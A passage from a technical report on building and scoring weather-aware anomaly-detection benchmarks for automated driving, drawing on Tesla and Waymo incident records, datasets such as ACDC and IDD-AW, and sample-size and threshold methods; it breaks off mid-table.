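The alleged defect is in the part of FSD that should detect when the cameras' view is too poor and warn the driver. This part resembles the whole-image monitors described earlier. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) found that in the crashes reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. According to Tesla's analysis, a later update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

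NHTSA found additional crashes in Tesla's responses. In each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. A vehicle is a known class, so these were failures of ordinary perception, not of anomaly detection. They are still relevant because fog or glare that hides a car can also hide a fallen sofa.

In July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla further questions, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), with answers due by 12 August. NHTSA asked for the greatest distances at which FSD can detect objects and at which it can classify them in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, along with the visibility range or fog density for those figures. Most anomaly benchmarks omit the visibility range and fog density. NHTSA also asked for the monitor's alarm thresholds, its numbers of correct and false alarms, and the number of fog, glare and dust examples in its training and test data. These answers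 could be more informative than the crashes, but Tesla can ask NHTSA to keep them confidential. The investigation appears to have still been open in early December 2026, with no recall announced.

### What crash records can establish

The Tesla records show that FSD was in use when crashes happened in poor visibility, and that its warnings came late or not at all. They also highlight glare, which has no separate category in ComsAmy, ClimaOoD or DriveOSS.

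These crash records cannot be used to rank weather conditions by danger. NHTSA defines reduced visibility as conditions that the vehicle cannot clear, and notes that wipers and headlights may deal with general rain and darkness. A low number of crashes at night or in rain could therefore result from this definition. NHTSA also believes that crashes may be under-reported because of limits in Tesla's data and labelling.

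Calculating a crash rate also requires the number of miles driven in the same conditions. If 3% of crashes happen in fog, the crash rate in fog is about three times the average when fog makes up 1% of the miles driven, but below average when it makes up 5%. NHTSA asked Tesla for mileage by month, vehicle model and driving mode, but not by weather.

False alarms are less visible in crash records than missed objects, because a car that brakes for nothing usually doesn't hit anything. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that NHTSA closed the investigation in July 2026, citing a low demonstrated hazard. A detector that often flags wet roads could therefore make a car unpleasant or impractical to use but have little effect on crash statistics.

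Investigators can show that an anomaly detector failed only if they know whether the object belonged to a class in the training data, what anomaly score the software gave it, and how the car used that score. Public records rarely contain any of this and often lack more basic details. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, describe how redactions in federal records limit what the public can learn about fatal crashes.

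### Weather limits on driverless services

A recall by Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, shows that a serious incident need not involve a detection failure. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. An anomaly benchmark would have counted this as a success because the software found the hazard, even though the car responded to it wrongly.

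The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. As an interim remedy, Waymo changed its maps and weather rules to keep cars away from faster roads when and where the risk of flooding was higher. It was still developing a permanent remedy at the time of the May report.

Flooding caused more trouble in the autumn. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Waymo paused its San Francisco service on 18 November after several cars could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams. Five days later, Waymo stopped service across the Bay Area before a storm. *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (ABC News, 2026) attributes this to forecasts of severe rain, unusually high tides and official advice to avoid nonessential travel.

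Limits can also depend on the road setting. Starting 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo from its freeways after cars repeatedly drove into active construction zones. In one incident, three cars entered a closed section of Highway 101 (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo also temporarily restricted its freeway driving in other markets. The published account doesn't say whether the cars failed to recognise the closure or recognised it and responded wrongly.

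These decisions show where an operator or regulator considers the whole service unsafe or impractical, for reasons that may have nothing to do with unknown objects. A city-wide flood warning, for example, is a good reason to stop even if every car can detect every obstacle. The pauses also affect crash statistics. If cars stay parked during the worst storms, a low number of storm crashes would be weak evidence that their detectors work in heavy rain.

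## Which conditions to sample and how many images of each

Benchmark designers have to decide what to measure before they collect any images. A taxi operator may want to know how often a detector will fail in a year on its own routes, while an engineer trying to improve the detector needs to know in which conditions it fails. If fog makes up 1% of the driving, failures in fog may hardly change the operator's figure, but they may be the ones the engineer needs to find.

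### Proportional samples and equal quotas

An operator would naturally sample each condition in proportion to how often it occurs. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, argues for this with the example of a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Its accuracy is 94% on a test set of 900 cats and 100 dogs, but 86% on one of 100 cats and 900 dogs. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so a test set would need that ratio to give the classifier's accuracy there, which is 90.7%.

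The mix of weather matters in the same way. Suppose a detector raises a false alarm in 2% of clear-weather images and 40% of adverse ones. Its overall rate is 5.8% if a tenth of the images are adverse and 21% if half are.

Sampling conditions in proportion to how often they occur gives an engineer too few images of the rare ones. *ACDC* reports that 10,000 labelled images from BDD100K included 765 with snow, 345 taken at night, 213 with rain and only 23 with fog. At that rate, a benchmark would need almost 110,000 images to include 250 foggy ones.

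Equal quotas avoid this problem, and their results can still give the operator an overall rate. If r_c is the failure rate in condition c and w_c is that condition's share of the driving, the overall rate is:

R = Σ w_c·r_c

In the example, the weighted average is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 40% = 5.8%, however many adverse images the benchmark contains. An operator that does 30% of its driving in adverse conditions can reweight the same results to get 13.4%. Wiesbrock, too, recommends reweighting existing test results in this way.

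Equal quotas do not necessarily make the overall rate less precise. The table gives 95% margins of error, in percentage points, for two ways of dividing 1,000 independent images.

| Rate | 900 clear, 100 adverse | 500 clear, 500 adverse |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms in clear weather (2%) | ±0.9 | ±1.2 |
| False alarms in adverse weather (40%) | ±9.6 | ±4.3 |
| Overall, with 10% adverse driving (5.8%) | ±1.3 | ±1.2 |

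The equal split more than halves the margin for adverse weather without any disadvantage to the operator. But an equal split among many conditions can make the overall rate less reliable. If clear city streets make up half of the driving but only a thirtieth of the images, chance errors there will strongly affect that rate, so such a common condition should get more than an equal share of the images.

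Reweighting requires some images from every condition that occurs, plus reasonable weights, which can come from weather records and mileage logs. It works only for quantities that average across images, such as the share of images with a false alarm at a fixed threshold, so it doesn't work for mIoU or AP. On ACDC, for example, a DeepLabv3+ network trained on Cityscapes had an mIoU of 45.7 in fog, 25.0 at night, 50.0 in rain and 42.0 in snow. The average of these is 40.7, but the network's mIoU on all the images together was 41.6.

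Some failures also do more harm than others. If h_c is the harm of one failure in condition c, the expected harm is Σ w_c·r_c·h_c. Suppose a detector misses 5% of obstacles on clear city streets, which make up half of the driving, and 30% on foggy highways, which make up 1%. If a miss on the highway does ten times as much harm, the foggy highway contributes slightly more to the total (0.030 compared with 0.025). Estimates of harm are disputed and depend on the vehicle's speed, so it is safer to apply them to the results, where anyone can change them, than to use them to set the number of images.

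An acceptable average may also hide a failure in one group. Wiesbrock imagines a train's detector that is allowed to miss at most one person in 100 million. It misses two in 100 million people with dark skin, but so few people with light skin that the average roughly meets the limit. Wiesbrock concludes that the detector must meet the limit for each group separately, and that testers must prove that it does. The same reasoning applies to weather, since excellent results on clear days do not help people the detector misses in fog.

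### Crossing weather with road setting

To separate the effect of weather from that of the road setting, designers need to include images of each kind of place in each kind of weather, as far as possible.

In *IDD-AW*, Shaik, Malreddy and colleagues (2023) introduced 5,000 labelled images of Indian roads in rain, fog, snow and low light. They trained one type of segmentation network on each of four datasets and tested each version on the same IDD-AW images. The table gives the mIoU on known classes, in percent, and shows what crossing can reveal.

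| Roads in the training images | Clear-weather training | Adverse-weather training |
|---|---|---|
| European | 46 (Cityscapes) | 48 (ACDC) |
| Indian | 54 (IDD) | 64 (IDD-AW) |

Adverse weather in the training data raised the score by 2 points with European roads and by 10 with Indian ones. Comparing only Cityscapes with IDD-AW would show a gain of 18 points, but not how much came from the roads, the weather or the combination of the two. Even the four results do not separate these effects perfectly, because the datasets differ in size and only IDD-AW uses the same camera as the test images.

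Test images need the same arrangement. Suppose a detector misses 5% of objects in clear cities, 15% in rainy cities and 20% in clear forests. Adding the increases for rain and forest to the clear-city rate predicts that it will miss 30% in rainy forests. The real figure could be 60%, and measuring it requires images of rainy forests.

Crossing weather with road setting also uses images efficiently, because each image provides information about both. *ClimaOoD* has only about 33 test images for each of its 36 cells, but an even split gives 200 for each kind of weather and 200 for each setting. That is enough to roughly estimate the average effect of fog, but the 33 images of fog in tunnels are too few to estimate its effect there.

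Some combinations of weather and road setting are impossible or nearly so. Rain does not fall inside a tunnel, and sandstorms do not reach polar roads. An image generator will still draw such scenes, and ClimaOoD's examples include a foggy tunnel. Benchmark designers should leave the impossible cells empty and report that they did. Requiring the same total for every row would fill those cells with scenes that no vehicle will meet.

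A benchmark with nearly equal numbers of images for each condition can still confound weather with road setting. IDD-AW has 1,500 images each for rain and fog and 1,000 each for snow and low light. But snow in India falls mainly in the mountains, so the snowy images probably show mostly mountain roads. The network trained on clear Indian roads scored 33 in snow, compared with 50 to 55 in the other three conditions. Either the snow or the mountains could explain the lower score.

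### Where to find the factors

Labels for weather and road setting combine several things. The "polar" and "desert" road settings in ComsAmy describe a climate as much as a road. ACDC's snow category includes both falling snow, which hides objects, and snow on the ground, which changes the road.

Standards for automated driving list conditions more carefully. The international standard ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023) provides a taxonomy for describing a vehicle's operational design domain, the set of conditions in which its driving system is designed to work. It lists the road's surface, edges, lanes and signs as separate attributes, and has further headings for junctions, special structures and temporary structures. Its environmental conditions include rainfall, snowfall, wind, particulates and illumination. BSI's *PAS 1883:2025* (2025) gives practical guidance on applying the standard.

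The taxonomy lists candidate conditions, but a benchmark need not sample all of them. Connectivity, for example, has its own heading but does not change what a camera records. The surface and edge of the road probably affect an anomaly detector more than the type of junction does, because unfamiliar surfaces and unclear edges have caused errors in other benchmarks.

A list of operating conditions can also miss problems inside the camera. In *WildDash*, Zendel, Honauer and colleagues started instead from a list of more than 1,000 things that can go wrong in computer vision and reduced it to ten groups of hazards, including blur, overexposure, underexposure, particles in the air, changes to the road's appearance, and dirt or drops on the windscreen. They grouped the hazards because real recordings rarely contain enough examples of each one, and because it is often impossible to tell from the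 image what caused an effect such as blur. They then labelled each group in each image as absent, low or high. A good benchmark would take its road and weather factors from the taxonomy and add glare and a wet windscreen from a hazard list.

### Covering pairs of conditions

Every added factor multiplies the number of cells. Seven kinds of weather, seven road settings, three light levels and three object distances make 441 combinations. A covering design reduces this number by requiring only that every pair of values from different factors appears together at least once. In the smallest example, which has three factors with two values each, four tests cover every pair, while testing every combination takes eight.

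| Test | Weather | Road setting | Light |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clear | City | Day |
| 2 | Clear | Highway | Night |
| 3 | Fog | City | Night |
| 4 | Fog | Highway | Day |

Any two values from different columns, such as fog and night, appear together in one of the rows.

The number of tests avoided by covering pairs or triples of conditions, instead of every combination, grows quickly with the number of factors. In *Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets*, Gladisch, Heinzemann and colleagues described a child crossing at a junction by ten factors, such as time of day, fog, street condition and contrast with the background. After they excluded impossible combinations, 9,216 remained. A planning program covered all pairs with 21 tests and all triples with 73. Random sets of 21 tests missed 28.5 of the 321 pairs on average, sets of 50 missed about 3,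 and even sets of 100 sometimes missed one or two.

The same program can extend an existing collection. Gladisch and colleagues already had eight scenarios, which covered 175 of the pairs, and needed 15 more scenarios to cover the rest. They also checked which classes appear together in Cityscapes. Its training images covered 89.8% of the possible pairs. Its validation images covered 82.9%, partly because they contain no tunnels.

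*Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) warns that a fault may depend on more factors than a covering design combines. The small table, for example, has no row for a foggy highway at night, so it would miss a fault that occurs only in that combination. How designers divide the factors also matters, as *M³-Test* (2026) points out for tests of systems that answer questions about images. If six adverse conditions each have three levels of severity, treating every level as a separate kind of weather and pairing it with seven road settings takes 126 tests. Treating severity as a separate factor takes only 42, but the tests may then never include dense fog on a highway.

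Wiesbrock objects to all combinatorial selection because it ignores how often each combination occurs. That is a good reason not to report one average over a covering set. Gladisch and colleagues instead want to know the outcome of each test. But one image per pair is too few for a road detector, which may fail on one foggy picture and succeed on the next. A sensible compromise is to fill the whole grid of weather and road setting, use a covering design to spread light, distance and surface within it, and reweight the results for each operator. In the example with 441 combinations, 49 of them, one per grid cell, are enough to cover all pairs of the four factors, as long as none is impossible.

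### How many objects each cell needs

The size of a cell depends on how precisely it must measure the detector. To estimate a detection rate p with a 95% margin of error d, a benchmark needs about this many independent objects:

n = 1.96²·p·(1 − p) / d²

For a detection rate of 80%, a margin of 5 percentage points requires n = 246. The table gives the margins for other values of n. The comparisons with existing benchmarks assume that images are split evenly across conditions and that each image contains one object.

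| Independent objects | Comparable to | Margin at 80% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | One of ComsAmy's 49 cells | ±25 points |
| 33 | One of ClimaOoD's 36 cells | ±14 points |
| 36 | One adverse condition in ComsAmy | ±13 points |
| 100 | – | ±8 points |
| 246 | – | ±5 points |
| 1,000 | – | ±2.5 points |

ComsAmy's 468 images would give each cell fewer than ten, so if the measured rate were 80%, the true rate could be anywhere from just over half to nearly 100%. Wiesbrock gives a simpler formula that omits the factor 1 − p, but it is accurate only when failures are rare. At the 20% miss rate used here, it gives a sample size of 307 objects instead of 246.

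Comparing two conditions takes more objects than measuring one. If a detector finds 80% of objects in clear weather and 70% in fog, a test with about 290 different objects in each condition has an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a drop from 80% to 75% with the same probability takes almost 1,100 objects in each.

Stricter safety limits also take more objects to prove. Wiesbrock's second formula gives the number of objects that must be tested to show that a failure rate is below a limit when the true rate is about half that limit. With a 5% risk of error in either direction, a limit of 20% takes about 130 objects and a limit of 2% takes about 1,550. Having 250 objects per cell is therefore enough to identify the conditions in which a detector does badly, but not enough to certify that it is safe in any of them.

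These formulas count independent objects, so ten frames of the same fallen ladder do not count as ten. A common correction divides the number of images by 1 + (m − 1)·ρ, where m is the number of images per drive and ρ measures how similar the results within a drive are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). *ICPR 2024 Competition on Safe Segmentation of Drive Scenes in Unstructured Traffic* (Shaik, Nagar and colleagues, 2024) lists 1,095 IDD-AW test images: 318 in rain, 313 in fog, 248 in snow and 216 in low light. About a fifth of IDD-AW's 202 drives are for testing, so each test drive supplies about 27 images. The 1,095 images are then equivalent to about 300 independent ones if ρ is 0.1, but only about 80, or 20 per condition, if ρ is 0.5.

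Spacing the images out helps, but the same object can still appear more than once. The ACDC team kept selected images at least 20 seconds or 50 metres apart, and the IDD-AW team left three seconds between them. A car at 50 km/h travels 42 metres in three seconds, so a large obstacle on a straight road could appear in two selected images. An anomaly benchmark should count each object once per condition, however many frames show it.

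### Images without anomalies

Each cell also needs images of roads with no anomaly, because nearly all driving is on such roads. ComsAmy has none, so it can't be used to measure how often a detector would stop a car on an empty wet road. With 250 anomaly-free images per cell, the margin of error is about 2 percentage points for a false alarm rate of 2% and 6 percentage points for a rate of 40%.

WildDash includes a different kind of negative test, with pictures such as an aquarium and a close-up of a white wall. These test whether a system recognises that it cannot work at all. A benchmark still needs plain photographs of rain to measure how often the detector gives a driver false alarms.

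### The same place and object in different weather

A paired design shows the same object in the same place with and without bad weather. This removes differences in object size, background and distance, and requires fewer images. Suppose a detector finds 68% of the objects both in clear weather and in fog, 12% only in clear weather, 2% only in fog and 18% in neither. Its detection rates are then 80% in clear weather and 70% in fog, as in the earlier example. About 100 pairs, or 200 images, are enough to detect this difference, compared with 580 images of unrelated objects.

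ACDC is the best precedent for pairing adverse and clear-weather images on real roads. It recorded each Swiss route once in fog, rain, snow or darkness and once on a clear day, then matched the frames by GPS position. Each adverse recording contains only one of the four conditions. The dataset includes 1,000 images each for fog, rain and snow and 1,006 for night. These images have no labelled anomalies, so researchers would have to insert them.

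The clear images also helped with labelling. Annotators first labelled only what they could recognise with certainty in the adverse image, then used the clear image and the original video to label regions obscured by fog or darkness. An anomaly benchmark could use the same method for an object left in place until the weather changes, which would let it include objects that weather hides completely.

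The two images in an ACDC pair can differ in more than weather or lighting. The camera was outside the windscreen in clear weather and at night but behind it in fog, rain and snow, so a comparison of clear and rainy images includes the effect of the glass. Traffic and parked cars also changed between the two drives. IDD-AW's pairs each consist of a colour image and a near-infrared image of the same moment in the same bad weather, with no clear-weather counterpart.

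Fixed cameras allow stricter pairing. The Met Office and National Physical Laboratory's *Assessing the ODD of AV perception sensors with confidence* (2024) describes a test site at Cardington in England, where cameras, lidars and radars recorded fixed targets at various distances for about two years while nearby instruments measured the weather. A similar site could keep a tyre and a box in view through every kind of weather. It would complement a varied set of roads but could not replace it, because it would have only one background.

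### Measured severity and matched objects

The instruments at Cardington measure how bad the weather is, which most image collections do not record. Connected Places Catapult's *Design considerations for ODD ontology* (2021) distinguishes physical properties of weather, such as droplet size and intensity, from its effects, such as visibility. Physical properties relate more directly to what happens to a sensor, while effects are easier to understand and more likely to appear in historical records. For fog and dust, visibility in metres is probably the better choice, because it determines how much contrast an object keeps at a given distance and lets past weather records supply the weights for an operator's route. Rain should be measured in millimetres per hour, night by a light reading, and snow by how much of the road it covers.

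A benchmark should include each condition at two or more levels of severity to show where a detector starts to fail. ACDC includes only the parts of its recordings in which the condition was intense. This makes failures easier to find but omits light fog, which can also cause false alarms.

The objects must also be comparable across cells. If every cell contains ten of each of the same 25 types of object, each cell has 250 objects and no condition gets an unusually easy mix. These types should be things that can appear almost anywhere, such as boxes, tyres, ladders and dogs. Camels and reindeer appear only in some places, so they belong in a supplement with its own results. The objects' distances from the camera should match across cells too.

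To make its test images resemble the whole dataset, IDD-AW required the average number of labelled objects per test image to be between 0.8 and 1.2 times the average for the whole dataset. It set similar limits on the number of pixels in most classes. An anomaly benchmark could apply the same limits between weather conditions, especially to the share of anomaly pixels, because AP depends on that share.

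Test roads should also be separate from training roads, or a network may detect anomalies by noticing what has changed on a street it saw in training. ACDC assigns 400 images of each condition to training and 500 to testing, and no place appears in both, even in different weather. IDD-AW keeps each drive within one split, which is a weaker separation because two drives can follow the same road. In the 2024 competition, the organisers also mixed all the IDD-AW test images and removed their weather labels, so teams could not use the labels to choose a different network for each condition. An anomaly benchmark should also mix its test images and withhold the labels from teams, but keep them for scoring.

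### Filling the cells

No single source of images can fill every cell well. Collecting real driving data takes time, depends on chance and can be dangerous, so Moustafa, Bieshaar and colleagues propose filling gaps in coverage with synthetic images. The table compares the main options for an anomaly benchmark.

| Source | Most useful for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Web photographs | Sandstorms, blizzards and large animals | No clear counterpart; object, distance and camera all vary |
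| Staged objects | Paired images at measured distances | The team must wait for the weather, and open highways are too dangerous |
| Objects inserted into real photographs | Highways, tunnels and existing weather datasets | The object may stand out more than a real one would |
| Simulation | Complete grids and rare combinations | Rendered scenes look unlike photographs even in clear weather |

The largest share of images should show staged objects, because only staging combines real weather, real objects and control over where the objects are. Where staging is unsafe, inserted objects are the next best choice, provided they fade with distance as real ones do. Web photographs are hard to fit into a crossed design, but they show scenes that no research team would think to stage. They work best as a separate test of whether the main results hold for unplanned scenes.

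A cell and its clear-weather counterpart should come from the same source, so that nobody mistakes a change of source for an effect of weather. Filling one or two cells from two sources also helps show how the sources differ. If a detector finds 80% of staged objects on rainy city streets but 95% of inserted ones, the insertion makes objects too easy to find, and the highway results probably share that error.

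Simulation can be more useful for planning than for the final test. A team could simulate every combination of weather and road setting, look for those in which a detector does much worse than its separate results for weather and road setting predict, and then use its limited supply of real photographs for those combinations.

### An example composition

The composition below is for a hypothetical benchmark. The numbers are counts of objects, 250 in most cells and 100 where suitable scenes are hard to find. Each cell has the same 25 types of object at the same range of distances, with five objects at each site. If results at the same site are slightly correlated (ρ = 0.1), the margin of error for a detection rate of 80% is about 6 percentage points in the larger cells and 9 in the smaller ones.

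Adverse cells reuse the sites of the clear-day cell in the same column. The clear-day cells for city streets and highways have 100 extra objects at sites in dry regions, for comparison with the dust cells. Inserted objects are used in all highway, tunnel and dust images, and in the clear-day images compared with the dust images. The rest use staged objects. Each cell also has one anomaly-free image per object, so 5,650 objects require about 11,300 images in total.

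A team with a smaller budget should drop cells before it reduces the number of objects in each. With 2,000 objects, it could sample city streets and highways on clear days, at night, in rain and in fog, with 250 objects in each of the eight cells. Spreading the 2,000 over all 26 cells would leave about 77 in each.

**Illustration: number of objects in each cell (a dash marks a cell that is impossible or too rare to fill)**

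| Condition | Levels of severity | City street | Highway | Country road | Forest track | Desert road | Tunnel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | – | 350 | 350 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| Clear night | Street lamps or moonlight; headlamps only | 250 | 250 | 250 | 100 | 100 | – |
| Rain | 2–10 mm per hour; over 10 mm | 250 | 250 | 250 | 100 | – | – |
| Fog | Visibility 100–300 m; under 100 m | 250 | 250 | 250 | 100 | – | – |
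| Snow | Wheel tracks visible; road fully covered | 250 | 250 | 250 | 100 | – | – |
| Dust | Visibility 100–300 m; under 100 m | 100 | 100 | – | – | 250 | – |

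## How to score and report results across conditions

Calculating FPR95 separately for fog, rain and night can hide a failure, even if the benchmark has plenty of images of every condition. The evaluator uses the labels to set a new detection threshold for each group, which a car driving into fog cannot do.

The problem is clearest when weather shifts every score by the same amount. For example, rain might weaken all of a network's logits, which would raise the energy of both the road and the cow. In clear weather, the scores of the imaginary detector from earlier follow N(0,1) for normal pixels and N(4,1) for anomaly pixels, and its threshold is 2.355.

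| Weather | FPR95 within the condition | Normal pixels flagged at 2.355 | Anomaly pixels missed at 2.355 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 1% | 1% | 5% |
| Every score 2 higher | 1% | 36% | under 0.1% |
| Every score 2 lower | 1% | under 0.1% | 64% |

AP and AUROC within each condition would stay the same too, because they depend only on how the pixels rank. A benchmark that reported only these three measures would show no effect of weather, although the car would brake for wet asphalt in the second row and drive into most obstacles in the third.

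FPR95 within a condition can also make an increase in misses look like an increase in false alarms. In the earlier example where anomalies became harder to see, FPR95 would rise from 1% to 9%, although only the misses increased at the fixed threshold.

### One threshold for all conditions

The alternative is to choose a threshold on clear validation images, keep it for every test condition, and report misses and false alarms separately for each condition. Yan and colleagues kept a validation threshold this way for DriveOSS. The validation roads should not appear in the test set.

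The most practical way to choose the threshold is to set a false alarm limit, such as an alarm on at most 1% of clear-weather images without anomalies. An operator can say how many needless stops it will accept, and finding this threshold requires no labelled anomalies. It does require many images, because 1% of 1,000 images is only ten, and the true rate could then be anywhere from about 0.4% to 1.6%.

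*MIRTO* (2026), a protocol for finding abnormal regions in brain scans, develops this approach in detail. It limits the average volume of healthy tissue wrongly flagged per validation scan and picks a threshold that stays within that limit. For the test scans, it reports the volume wrongly flagged, because the limit was used only to choose the threshold. It also calculates a threshold matched to the test scans, but only as a diagnostic. The difference between results at the two thresholds is the threshold-transfer gap.

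Road benchmarks could use the same diagnostic. In the table above, the detector still separates anomalies from road well in rain. The whole loss is a transfer gap, so recalibrating the scores might be enough. A detector that does badly even at the matched threshold needs better features or training.

A threshold chosen in one setting sometimes works almost as well in another. *Mitigating Distributional Shift in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation from Unlabelled Data* (2024) tested a network that flags its own segmentation mistakes on drives in London, the New Forest and Scotland. With the threshold chosen for London, the network's F0.5, which combines precision and recall but weights precision more, was 0.784 in Scotland. The best possible threshold for Scotland would have given 0.785. F0.5 in London was 0.893, so the choice of threshold explains almost none of the drop in Scotland.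 These drives compare places, though, and fog or darkness may shift the scores more.

Software can still respond to the weather when the threshold is fixed. A detector may raise its own threshold when it recognises fog, or adapt to each image as ATTA does, as long as its developers set the rule in advance and the rule uses only sensor data.

### Counting objects instead of pixels

Pooling pixels gives large objects most of the influence on the score. Suppose a test contains five cows close to the camera, each covering 273,000 pixels, and 20 distant boxes of 2,500 pixels each. A detector that finds every cow and misses every box still detects 96% of the anomaly pixels, so its FPR95 could be excellent even though it missed 20 of 25 objects. Rai and colleagues also warn that pixel measures may not penalise a missed small anomaly. Pooling likewise favours conditions with more data, so the few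 anomaly points from DriveOSS's night drives would have little influence on a pooled score.

SegmentMeIfYouCan therefore also scores connected regions of pixels, which Chan and colleagues call components. For a true anomaly region k, let P be all the predicted regions that touch it, taken together, and let A be the pixels of the other true anomalies. The adjusted overlap is:

sIoU(k) = |k ∩ P| / |(k ∪ P) \ A|

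For a predicted region p, let T be the true anomalies that it touches. The share of p that is correct is:

PPV(p) = |p ∩ T| / |p|

A true region counts as found if its sIoU is above a cut-off τ, and as missed otherwise. A predicted region counts as a false alarm if its PPV is τ or less. With TP regions found, FN missed and FP false alarms, the combined score is:

F1 = 2·TP / (2·TP + FN + FP)

The benchmark averages F1 over eleven cut-offs from 0.25 to 0.75.

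Removing A changes the score when one prediction covers two neighbouring objects. If a predicted region of 220 pixels covers two boxes of 100 pixels each, the ordinary overlap for either box is 100/220, or 0.45. The adjusted overlap is 100/120, or 0.83, so both boxes count as found at every cut-off. This is reasonable for driving, where it hardly matters whether the software detects the two objects as one obstacle or two.

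The table shows how much the choice of measure can change a comparison. It gives results on RoadObstacle21, which has 388 true regions, with misses and false alarms counted at a cut-off of 0.25. Road inpainting and SynBoost reconstruct the image and flag the parts that differ from the original. Maximised entropy trains the network to give uncertain predictions for foreign objects.

| Method | AP | FPR95 | Regions missed | False alarms | Mean F1 |
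|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road inpainting | 52.6 | 47.1 | 79 | 580 | 40.2 |
| SynBoost | 70.3 | 3.1 | 133 | 352 | 40.4 |
| Maximised entropy | 85.1 | 0.8 | 136 | 151 | 54.2 |

Road inpainting scores far worse than the other two methods on both pixel measures, but it missed the fewest obstacles. It also raised more false alarms, so its F1 score is level with SynBoost's.

These object-level scores have two weaknesses for testing weather. By default, Chan and colleagues choose the threshold that gives the best pixel F1 on the test labels, so the threshold depends on those labels and favours large objects. Teams may instead submit their own maps of flagged pixels, which lets them use a fixed threshold.

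The other weakness of overlap is that it mixes misses with false alarms. Suppose a detector flags a box of 2,500 pixels together with a reflection of 10,000 pixels that touches it. The sIoU is 0.2, and the box counts as missed even though the detector flagged all of it. In rain, this could make many false alarms look like misses.

A weather benchmark could avoid this by counting an object as found when the detector flags at least half of its pixels, and by counting false alarms only on images without anomalies. A detector that flagged the whole frame would then find every object but raise a false alarm on every empty road. If each site has a picture with the object and one without, the evaluator can also check whether the detector flags the same spot when the object is absent. If it does, the detection shouldn't count.

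### False alarms outside the road

Benchmarks also differ in how much of each image they score. Based on Chan and colleagues' figures, the scored area is about 15% of the pixels in LostAndFound, 39% in RoadObstacle21 and 96% in RoadAnomaly21. De Martino and colleagues argue that scoring only the road region hides detections outside it that would cause needless alarms when the software processes the whole image.

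The LostAndFound test described earlier supports this. The choice of region even reversed the FPR95 ranking of two compact versions of PixOOD. The version built on DINOv2 did better than the one built on DINOv3 on the road alone (1.8 compared with 14.6) but worse on the full frame (70.5 compared with 62.1).

The full-frame result needs some caution because the labels may be incomplete. De Martino and colleagues describe LostAndFound as fully labelled, but Chan and colleagues say that only the obstacles and the road surface are labelled. Some of the alarms beside the road could be unlabelled objects, but such objects are unlikely to explain a false positive rate of 60% or 70%, which means that most of the scenery was flagged.

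PixOOD did better on OSDaR-AR, a railway dataset with inserted obstacles and labels for the full frame. After training on railway scenes, the two versions had APs of 44 and 57 at the highest resolution, and both had an FPR95 of about 30. That is still too many false alarms, but it shows that not every detector scores very poorly on the full frame.

Weather makes it more important to choose which part of the image to score. The night sky got high anomaly scores in the ACDC-POC images, and a road-only score would leave out those false alarms. But a false alarm in the sky matters less than one in the car's path. It is fairest to report false alarms on the road separately from those elsewhere.

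Annotators should draw the road outline on the clear image of the same site. If they draw it on the foggy image, they will probably stop where the road fades out, which excludes the hardest part of the road from the test. SegmentMeIfYouCan's void label carries a similar risk, because the test is easier in conditions with more void pixels.

### Objects that nobody can see

If fog or darkness hides a tyre on the road from a person looking at the image, should the detector be penalised for missing it?

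Whether to count objects hidden by fog depends on the purpose of the score. A safety score has to include them, because hitting a hidden tyre still damages the car. In a comparison of two detectors on the same camera images, objects that leave no trace in the images add only noise. Suppose a benchmark's foggy scenes contain 100 objects, and annotators can see 70 of them in the images. A detector finds 63 of the visible objects and 3 of the others. Its detection rate is 90% for visible objects and 66% overall, and the benchmark should publish both. If annotators worked from the foggy images alone, the benchmark could report only the 90%, and it would count the three other detections as false alarms.

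*ACDC* already records the information needed for this distinction. Its mask of uncertain regions marks the pixels whose label changed once annotators could consult the clear image and the video. Pixels that stayed unclear even then have no label and aren't scored.

The dataset's uncertainty score, AUIoU, uses these masks. A network supplies a confidence value for each pixel, and pixels below a threshold are treated as uncertain. The score rises where the mask also marks those pixels as uncertain and falls where it doesn't, and it is averaged over many thresholds. A DeepLabv3+ network trained on ACDC scored 70.0 with full confidence at every pixel, but only 67.8 with its softmax confidence and 73.3 with the true masks as its confidence. The gain from the true masks was largest at night, at 8 points.

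An anomaly benchmark could reuse the masks but not the AUIoU score. AUIoU rewards high uncertainty on a patch of thick fog, but flagging that patch as an anomaly is a false alarm if the road behind it is empty.

*MUSES* (Brödermann, Bruggemann and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to 2,500 Swiss images taken in clear weather, fog, rain and snow, both by day and at night. To settle unclear regions, annotators could also consult lidar, neighbouring frames, a brightened copy of the image and data from an event camera, which records changes in brightness. The resulting labels mark each pixel as easy, hard to assign to a particular object, or hard to assign to a class.

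Lidar is a good reference at night and records the same moment as the camera, but it is less reliable in bad weather. Brödermann and colleagues show a scene in which distant cars are visible in the photograph but the lidar points are too poor to label them. For fog and snow, a clear image of the same site is a better reference, provided the object has not moved. The team can measure the position of staged objects when placing them, and the software records the position of inserted ones.

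### WildDash's hazard scores

WildDash was an early attempt to report results by hazard. For each of its ten hazards, Zendel and colleagues calculated a network's mIoU on known classes separately for images with no, low and high severity. The hazard's impact is:

impact = 1 − min(low, high) / max(low, none)

A value of 0 means no effect, and 0.5 means performance halved. The table gives some results for a network trained on Vistas and tested on 141 images.

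| Hazard | mIoU: none | low | high | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
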